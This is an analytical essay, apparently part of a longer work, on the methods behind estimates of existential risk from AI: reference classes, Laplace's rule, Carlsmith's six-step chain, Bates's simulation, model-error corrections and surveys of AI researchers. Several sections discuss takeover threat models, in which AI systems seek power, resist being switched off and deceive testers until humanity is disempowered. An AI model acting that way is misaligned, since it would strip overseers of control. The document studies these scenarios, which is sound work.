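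Asteroids between one and ten kilometres across are more likely to hit, at about 1 in 120,000 for the next century, and comets may add about as much again. Craters don't show how many people would survive such an impact. If 6% of these impacts caused human extinction, the risk of extinction would be about one in a million. If none did, it would be far lower. The pseudonymous blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that we can estimate how often an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives, but not whether people would manage to deflect it. So even our best-grounded extinction estimate is much more reliable about how often impacts happen than about whether people could prevent or survive them.

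Ord's book lists a one in a million chance for asteroids and a 1 in 10 chance for AI in the same table and format, but the AI estimate has no record behind it comparable to the craters left by past impacts.

### Looking for cases like AI

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no record comparable to the craters could exist for existential risk from AI. The two computer scientists think governments should ignore these estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, by deducing it from a theory, or by asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement, but that judgement needs support from one of the other two.

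Past cases are useful for estimating an event's probability only if the process that produced them resembles the one that will produce the event. Coin tosses are ideal. Narayanan and Kapoor say that for car accidents, the estimate might shift by 20% or so depending on which drivers an insurer counts, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political upheavals are harder to estimate this way, and extinction by AI is harder still. People have suggested comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

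They also argue that there is no theory from which to deduce the number. An asteroid is a purely physical system, so scientists can work out the energy of an impact from its size and speed. The unknowns about AI, by contrast, concern technological progress and government. Some researchers have assumed that general AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, and used that to predict when it will arrive. Even if the assumption is right, the predicted date doesn't tell us whether people would stay in control afterwards.

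Data without a theory can mislead badly, as titotal shows with terrorism. The death tolls of more than 13,000 recorded attacks over about fifty years follow a neat curve. Titotal extended the curve to the whole human race and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years, but advised readers not to take the figure very seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the extension adds another seven. The exponent that sets the curve's steepness also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven powers of ten that difference changes the answer by a factor of about thirty billion. A similar curve for deaths caused by AI would be less reliable, because there have been far fewer of them and today's systems aren't the ones people fear.

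The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that almost every event looks unique until you describe it more broadly. They quote Philip Tetlock on "Grexit", the possibility that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done that, but countries had often failed to reach agreement in negotiations, withdrawn from treaties and converted their currencies under pressure, and a forecaster could start from any of these. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against launching had no large statistical trials to rely on either, only rough, disputable judgements, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch.

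Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference between Grexit and AI is one of degree. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) helps show how large that difference is, because it collects the reference classes and works out the numbers.

One of his classes is what happens to other species when a much more intelligent one appears. The share that died out ranged from zero to 67%, depending on what he counted, with a weighted average of 6.7%. Another class covers other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids, supernovae and engineered germs, which averaged 0.005%. Serious defects in consumer products averaged 2.3%. An extrapolation from accidents with current AI systems gave 0.07%, though he calls it tenuous. His estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes.

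His class of threatening inventions gave 3.9%, even though no invention has ever killed everybody. The figure comes from a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, which is half divided by one more than the number of tries. Counting each of around eighty threatening inventions as a try gives about 0.6%, while grouping them into seven categories gives about 6%. We can't tell from history which way of counting is right.

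Critics call this sort of argument "reference class tennis" because each side keeps returning to its favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff rightly answers that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which one you have to believe in to get a high or a low number. His averages differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mainly because humans have been very bad for other animals, while nothing has yet wiped out humanity. Somebody who says one in a billion has to give the animal comparison practically no weight, because its average is 6.7%, and even a 1% chance that it is the right comparison brings the total to nearly 0.07%. Most of these classes can't support an estimate of 90%, so somebody who gives one needs a separate argument for why AI is worse than nearly everything on the list. The classes do little to narrow down estimates between those extremes.

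### Counting the years in which nothing happened

One formula seems to need no comparisons at all. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to fail to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. If the chance is the same each day, and every possible value of that chance seemed equally likely before you started watching, then after n days without a failure the probability of one on the next day is 1/(n + 2). Davidson's *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives other uses of the formula. For example, the London skyscraper known as the Gherkin had stood for 19 years in 2022, so the rule gave a 1 in 21 chance that it would collapse in the next year.

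The chance of getting through a longer period without the event is the product of the chances for each year. After n years without the event, the chance of another such year is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance of one more after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Most of the terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) as the chance of getting through the next m years. The chance that the event happens at some point in those years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

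The rule's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction in the next ten years depends on when we start counting. If the danger began in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, four years have passed without extinction and the estimate is 10/15, or 67%. If it began in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name, seventy years have passed and the estimate is 10/81, or about 12%. If we count from the origin of our species, roughly 300,000 years ago, it is about 0.003%.

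| Counting from | Quiet years (n) | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 67% |
| 1956 | 70 | 12% |
| Origin of our species | 300,000 | 0.003% |

The estimate depends heavily on the starting point. Davidson advises starting when the event first became much more likely than before, which is sensible for the collapse of a skyscraper, since that can't happen before the building exists. For AI, much of the disagreement is about when extinction became much more likely. Someone who thinks current systems are harmless would say that the starting point hasn't been reached yet.

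The 12% is close to Hubinger's figure only by coincidence. The rule uses no information about AI and would give the same 12% to anything that hasn't happened since 1956. Counting from 2022, it gives 67% to extinction by AI and another 67% to extinction by nuclear war. These can't both be right, since humanity can die out only once and the two add up to more than 100%.

Davidson's main complaint is that the rule is much too pessimistic at the start. Before there is any track record, it gives a 50% chance of the event in the first year, which would have meant even odds of nuclear war in 1950 and of the Gherkin collapsing in its first year. Counting in months instead raises the first-year chance to 12/13, or 92%. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* offers a fix for this dependence on units. Davidson prefers to replace the 50% with a reasonable first-year chance, taken from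 comparable cases or common sense. With a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, the ten-year risk is about 1% whether you count from 2022 or from 1956. With 1 in 100, it is about 9% and 6% respectively. The starting date now matters much less, but someone still has to estimate the first-year chance, which for AI is the number we wanted to find.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson used a more elaborate version of the method to estimate when artificial general intelligence would arrive. He treated years, researchers' working time and computing power as attempts that had so far failed. His central estimate was 8% by the end of 2036, but other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%, and he warned that different people using the method would get different results. By April 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for transformative AI,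 a somewhat higher bar, was 2032, according to Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Counting failures was a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't account for how close the latest attempts came to success.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The other approach is to describe how the catastrophe would come about and estimate the probability of each stage. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It estimates the probability of one kind of disaster by 2070, in which AI systems with faulty objectives try to gain power, because power is useful for almost any objective, and people permanently lose control of them. Each stage's estimate assumes that all the earlier stages have happened.

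| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
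| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's original estimate was therefore about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He doesn't seem to have published new values for the steps, but raising only the third and fifth from 40% to 60% gives 11.6%.

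A critic can use the table to find the steps where they disagree with him. Someone who thinks companies will refuse to use dangerous systems would dispute the second step or the fourth. New evidence can also be used to update the step it bears on. The dates for transformative AI that Growiec and Prettner collect from various forecasts run from 2027 to 2047, which makes 65% by 2070 look low. Raising that step to 95% and keeping the others the same brings the total to 7.5%.

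### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

Multiplying six steps at 90% each gives only 53%, and people who don't like to sound certain may say 90% when they should say 99%. Some critics of Carlsmith think that splitting almost any event into enough stages can make it look unlikely.

Titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. Titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore how the stages were connected. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown that he is stronger than you thought, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50%.

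For example, suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage is 50%. If he survives it, he is probably strong, so his chance of surviving the second rises to 82%. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, but his chance of surviving all six stages is about 27%.

To address this problem, Carlsmith defines every step as conditional on the earlier ones and adds an appendix about the risks of arguing in stages. The definition is correct but hard to apply. For the fifth step, a reader has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and judge how good people there are at controlling AI. They are probably not very good at it, or they would have stopped the damage earlier, but the damage may have frightened them into acting. A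 reader who answers with today's world in mind will get the step wrong, possibly in either direction.

The chain also leaves out catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI and any disaster after 2070. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people could permanently lose any real say over their future through gradual changes in institutions, without a dramatic catastrophe. Carlsmith says he covers only one kind of worry, so his 5% can't be used as a total p(doom) unless you add something for the rest.

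Chains can still be useful. As titotal says, events that need several things to go wrong really are less likely than events that need only one, and Silver's reasoning would have worked for most of the outsiders who led early polls before Trump. People asked directly for the chance of an AI takeover can easily focus on how frightening the outcome would be and forget the steps before it.

For his essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates compared the two ways of asking in a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. He asked for the probabilities of steps adapted from Carlsmith's, given that general AI is invented, and for the overall chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, and the averages for the steps multiplied to 18.7%. Among the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The step-by-step estimates were a fifth to a quarter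 lower, but this was a small group of volunteers, and we can't tell which estimates were nearer the truth.

### Where a lay reader's inputs come from

If someone with no training in AI reads Carlsmith's report, puts in their own six numbers and gets 8%, they have chosen each number in the same way they would have chosen 8% directly, though the result looks more scientific. Carlsmith calls his own estimate "highly-unstable" and says he mainly wants to set out the arguments so that people can debate them.

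Errors in the inputs also compound. If every one of Carlsmith's numbers is a fifth too high, the correct total is about 1.3%, and if every one is a fifth too low, it is about 13%. So a reader who is slightly but consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic can be wrong by a factor of three or four.

Splitting a question into steps separates the parts a lay reader can reasonably judge from the parts they can't, though it may not make the answer more accurate. Whether companies will want to use very capable AI depends on money and competition, and plenty of people who can't program have sensible opinions about it. Whether a system that seeks power is much easier to build than one that doesn't is a technical question. In Bates's survey, the self-described experts and the whole group roughly agreed about most of the steps, including how hard it would be to make AI safe. They disagreed mainly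 about whether a misbehaving system would go on to disempower everybody, which the experts put at 76% and the whole group at 57%. That question is partly about armies, governments and power grids, so AI expertise may not help much with it. Bates also notes that the experts may have become experts because they were already worried.

### Bates's 1.6%

Bates mainly wanted to know how accounting for the uncertainty in each step would change the estimate. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. He picked one survey answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. This gave a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure.

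In about half of the runs the risk of catastrophe was below 3%, and in about 5% of them it was 50% or more. Bates explains that so many results were low because the steps are multiplied together, so one very low answer keeps the total low however high the others are. In his example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. His headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of all the runs, a kind of average that very small values pull down strongly.

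The ordinary average of the same 5,000 runs is close to 15%, the estimate published by the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund whose essay contest Bates had entered. The ordinary average is the right measure of the probability of catastrophe, so the 1.6% figure doesn't show that everybody else was mistaken. If the risk is either 0.1% or 30%, for example, and each is equally likely, the geometric mean is 1.7%. But out of a thousand such worlds, half at each level of risk, about 150, or 15%, would end in catastrophe, and someone who offered bets at 1.7% would lose a lot of money.

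The puzzle about aliens was different because researchers had an average *number* of civilisations, and a large average is consistent with a good chance of none. Bates repeats the blogger Scott Alexander's example, in which God flips a coin and makes either ten billion civilisations or none besides ours. The average is five billion, but seeing none shouldn't surprise anybody. With AI, each run already produces a probability, and averaging the probabilities gives the answer.

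Bates partly concedes this, saying that you could "argue the toss" over whether 1.6% is the right figure for betting, and that he doesn't want to put too much weight on it. Picking the estimate for each step from a different respondent is another weakness. Somebody who thinks AI is very hard to align probably also thinks it is hard to contain, and random picking breaks that connection and creates combinations of beliefs that nobody holds.

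His spread is still useful for deciding what to find out. If the risk is probably small but might be enormous, learning which is very valuable. Bates found that his safe and dangerous worlds differed most in their answers on containment, meaning whether people could stop a misbehaving system from taking over. He would like researchers to spend more time on that question and less on predicting when AI will arrive.

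### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has gone further with harms smaller than extinction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses methods from engineers who study accidents. These engineers draw a tree of the failures that could combine to cause a disaster, or of everything that might follow from a single failure, and put a probability on each branch. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach to cyberattacks, including ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

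The cyberattack models are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading into it. The researchers feed in scores from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of how well AI systems can hack. A system that is good at one stage of an attack tends to be good at the others, so the scores also account for much of the connection between stages, which Silver overlooked. The networks can give the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but not how much success at one stage raises the chance of success at another.

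An extinction model could use the same methods for its early steps, since people can test what AI systems can do and whether they deceive their testers. But nobody can test the step at which humanity permanently loses control. By contrast, criminals keep attacking companies, so a bad ransomware model will eventually make predictions that prove wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists explicit causes and the ability to take in new evidence as strengths of Bayesian networks, but warns that the networks become hard to compute and to fill with numbers as they grow.

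The newest work on extinction itself is more cautious about numbers than Carlsmith was. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* analyses the ways civilisation could fail separately from their probability, and says that a figure would need an explicit probabilistic model and supporting evidence. The economists Growiec and Prettner write p(doom) as a formula that combines the probabilities of four scenarios. They call those probabilities highly uncertain and focus on how much it would be worth paying to reduce the risk.

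### When the model itself is wrong

Any calculated risk assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that for very small risks this assumption can matter more than everything in the calculation. A report that gives one in a billion has really given the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full chance has two parts:

chance of catastrophe = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

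In the example, the report looks very solid, and you think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, you put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate of one in a billion. The total risk is just over one in a million. If the catastrophe did happen, the report would almost certainly have been flawed.

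The chance that a paper has a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the theory, the model built from it, or the arithmetic. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

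If you accept the asteroid estimate of 1 in 300 million, you might still think there is a 1% chance that the argument behind it is wrong, for example about how big an asteroid has to be. If the risk in that case would be 1 in 10,000, your overall estimate should be about one in a million, which is Ord's figure. A separate argument that reaches the same answer helps, because both would have to be wrong, so it matters that the evidence from craters and telescopes agrees.

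A small chance of error in the reasoning hardly matters for an estimate like 10%, which Ord and colleagues say it might change to 10.001%. It matters a great deal for estimates near 0% or 100%. If there is a 10% chance that Huang's reasons are wrong, and a 10% risk if they are, his estimate rises from zero to 1%. If there is a 5% chance that Yampolskiy's reasons are wrong, and a 20% risk if they are, his estimate falls from 99.99% to about 96%.

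Trying to avoid overconfidence can lead to estimates that are far too high. Titotal imagines a friend called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes. Asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next fifty years, Ed says 5%, because he thinks anything lower would be overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed was right that he might be mistaken, but that isn't a reason to think an eruption is likely.

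For AI, the chance that the argument is flawed is far higher than 1 in 1,000. Nobody has tested a chain like Carlsmith's six steps, and a fair-minded reader might think it as likely as not that they leave out something important. That reader would then average Carlsmith's 5% with the risk they would estimate without his argument. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 0.1% gets 2.6% overall, and someone who would otherwise say 30% gets 17.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who allow for errors in their models must end up guessing, since no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong.

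## What surveys of AI researchers show

If forecasters of extinction end up guessing, it seems sensible to ask AI researchers for their guesses. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has done so four times since 2016, in work led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the third round, which was conducted in October 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. The team emailed everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 18,500 emails arrived and 2,778 people replied, making this the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time.

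### What the researchers estimated

The general question was how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is close to the definition of an existential catastrophe. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%.

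The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If you think each respondent is equally likely to be right, the mean is the right summary, for the same reason it was for Bates's 5,000 runs. But the mean, unlike the median, depends heavily on how carefully the people who answered 70% had thought about the question.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines oversimplified the result, because the survey question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Katja Grace, who led the survey, says she can't tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. When a 2022 forecasting tournament asked specifically about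 human extinction by 2100, the AI experts gave a median estimate of 3%.

The general question also has no deadline. Another version asked about the next 100 years, and its median was 5% too. At a constant rate, 5% over a century is about half a per cent per decade, a twentieth of the lower bound that Hubinger gave for the next ten years. So unless they expected nearly all of the century's risk to come at the start, typical respondents in 2023 were much less worried than Hubinger, though people often cite the survey in support of warnings like his.

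Grace and colleagues randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the question. They also asked everyone how likely various long-run outcomes would be if machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst outcome listed was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
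| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, if machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The group asked the general question and the group asked about loss of control gave similar answers, although their medians were 5% and 10%. On the general question, 47% gave 10% or more and at least half gave 5% or less, so hardly anybody chose a number in between. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of a group gives at least 10%. That share was four percentage points higher on the loss-of-control question, which was enough to move it past half.

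A catastrophe from losing control of AI can't be more likely than one from AI advances of any kind. But different people answered the two questions, and the four-point gap between their answers could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence of incoherence. Stronger evidence is that about 200 of the researchers said some milestone was less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues had to discard those answers.

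Their forecasts of dates also varied greatly with the wording of the question. Some researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and as a group they put it 17 years away. Others gave the chance for particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. The averaged forecasts were 2047 for machines that can do every task but 2116 for machines that can do every job, even though jobs presumably consist of tasks. The researchers gave these inconsistent answers despite being used to numbers and working on the subject every day, so their 5% estimate deserves the same caution as the dates.

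### Who chose to answer

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a response rate of 15%, which is ordinary for a survey of its size. One reader objected that many AI researchers aren't worried about the technology, may never have opened the survey for that reason, and would have given lower estimates.

People who turn up because a topic interests them can give very different answers from everybody else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. The researchers' mean was 16.2% on almost the same question. Some of that gap has other causes, since the organisers offered ranges to choose from, added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and asked it more than two years later.

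Grace replied to the objection in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team had paid people $50 to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and extinction first came up on the third page. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction question. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Her best argument is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the issue also gave a median of 5%, so worried activists can't have produced that figure.

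We still don't know what the 85% who didn't reply think. On the question that everybody got, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If only 48% of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, the median for the whole group would drop below 5%. A ten-point difference between people who answer a survey and people who ignore it is plausible, and Grace has no way to rule it out. She compared public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and researchers with over 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. People in Asia replied a little less often, and since researchers who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, this probably lowered the result slightly.

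Even if every researcher who didn't reply to the survey thinks the danger is zero, about a thousand published AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Grace says people used to assume that nobody who works in AI worries about this, and a thousand researchers are enough to refute that.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023, got 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

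This is almost certainly the survey that the American commentator Richard Hanania describes without naming. He dates it to December 2024 and says that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. This fits Portfolio's report that 26% of respondents gave at least 25%.

The median doubled in 14 months mostly because of the jump described above. Across the three versions of the question combined, about 47% of researchers gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. That is a difference of four or five researchers in every hundred, and the 2024 survey had a lower response rate and a partly different group of people. The mean rose by about two percentage points. Worry probably increased somewhat, but it would be wrong to say that researchers now think the risk is twice as high.

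The estimates also do not simply follow the speed of progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", so non-experts have no consensus to rely on. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy. Both have a point. The upper quartile is 25 times the lower, so most of these researchers must be far from the best estimate, whatever it is. But three quarters of them gave 1% or more, and anyone who is sure that the risk is one in a million has to explain why so many of them are wrong.

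Earlier surveys that Grace and colleagues summarise show similar disagreement. In 2019, researchers at two of the same conferences gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36% of the computational linguists surveyed agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though "plausible", like Coxon's "could", doesn't specify a probability.

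The December 2024 answers were 21 months old when they were published, a long time in AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% told Grace's team that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, and support for slowing down is not a probability estimate, but the direction of the change fits the rise in the mean.

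### What the worried and the unworried know

Understanding AI research doesn't settle how likely an existential catastrophe is. Researchers' own estimates range from 0% to 70%, even though 55% of them said in 2023 that other people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. More experience doesn't seem to raise or lower their estimates. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with twenty years or more in their field. Samuel Marks has remarked that more senior people at AI companies are generally more worried, but that pattern doesn't hold for published researchers as a whole.

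The knowledge that matters may be familiarity with the arguments about losing control of AI. Field (2025) investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, during an AI safety fellowship at Cambridge. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The agreement ratings show which participants are more worried than others, but they can't be converted into a probability.

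One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as staying switched on or, as in Carlsmith's six steps, gaining power. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it, which is too low, since some of the 63% had heard the name. Grace's respondents rated taking actions to attain power, which the idea predicts, the least likely of eleven traits that leading AI systems might have by 2043. It was the only trait to which the median researcher gave less than an even chance.

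In Field's survey, the least worried people knew the least about safety ideas. For example, 41% of those who knew little about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well. The most worried people, however, were slightly less familiar with machine learning. So ranking these experts by technical knowledge would lead a reader to trust different people than ranking them by knowledge of the safety arguments.

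Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through the fellowship, and they know these ideas and worry about AI as part of their jobs. About 25 people said they knew scalable oversight, and about four of them (15%) thought that we can always turn AI off. If ten of the 25 were safety researchers and none of those ten thought so, then four of the other 15 did, or 27%. The gap between those 15 and the people who didn't know scalable oversight would then be about half as large as it looks.

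Experts can accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of the sample couldn't have explained instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed with a very close claim, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the belief that AI will destroy humans, and another named the belief that this is impossible.

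### Whether the worry or the reading came first

If the correlation between reading the arguments and worrying about AI is real, it may be because the arguments are good, or at least persuasive. People who are already worried may also seek out the arguments, while people who find the idea silly never read the papers. Or people may pick up both the worry and the vocabulary from friends or at work.

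Grace and colleagues have the same problem. On the extinction questions, researchers who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little gave 5%. They point out that more thought should improve a prediction, but that people may think about a topic because it worries them. (They also report that 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome. Another of their tables gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, so one of the two must contain a mistake.)

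Field's survey included an experiment that could in principle separate these explanations, because it randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings or forecasts: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why machines might pursue the wrong goals, an older piece by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading.

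Worry rose slightly, but Field could not distinguish the increase from chance, and the dramatic forecast had no more effect than the news story. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews, but the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. Only 87 people got far enough to be included, about 22 per text. Answers to the statement about overstated risks varied so much between people that a comparison of two groups of that size would miss any difference below about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but a few minutes of reading is a weak intervention, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

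A better experiment would need many more people, about 360 in each group to reliably detect a shift of a quarter of a point by comparing final answers. A survey the size of Grace's could supply them. The experiment should ask for a probability, then randomly assign people to read the best case for worry, the best case against it, both, or something unrelated, and ask again some months later. If the arguments themselves raise concern, people who read both sides should end up more worried than people who read neither. To test the other explanation, that worry leads to reading, the researcher could offer everyone further reading at the end and check whether the people who open it are mostly those who were worried at the start.

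Even a clear result would show only that the arguments persuade people. Bad arguments can do that too, which is why one group should read the case against. A critic could still say that one side had better writers.

### Pressures on insiders

Even if building AI systems gives some people a better sense of the danger, everyone else learns about it only through what those people choose to say, and they have reasons both to overstate and to understate it. Coxon wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). An engineer who thinks the work might kill everyone also has to explain, at home as well as in public, why they still do it, so it is more comfortable to believe that the risk is small.

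Other pressures could raise estimates. Critics suspect companies of exaggerating the risk to generate commercial hype, and safety researchers' jobs and grants depend on other people taking the danger seriously. On a team where most people say 20%, someone who says 0.1% may seem uninformed. The average opinion among a company's staff also depends on who joins and who stays, since people who think the danger is enormous may join to work on safety, refuse to join, or resign, as Coxon did.

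Grace's survey avoids some of this because the answers are anonymous, so respondents don't have to sound sensible for the press. Researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median, 5%, which suggests that a salary from an AI company doesn't push people strongly one way, unless opposite pressures cancel out. But "industry" covers many firms that are nowhere near building superintelligence. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team thinks its newest sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less and less at the conferences it draws on. So we learn least from the surveys about the people who have seen the most advanced systems, such as Hubinger's and Coxon's colleagues. An anonymous survey inside those companies could show whether Coxon is right that people there are more frightened than they admit.

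## Lay estimates and how the wording of the question moves them

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction caused by AI. The institute also put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, who writes for the institute. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

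Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses these answers in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). His first thought was that recruiting the experts might have been unnecessary: "We could have just asked random people on the internet." Hobby forecasters have since given similar numbers. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 Metaculus users gave a mean of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, about three percentage points of it from AI.

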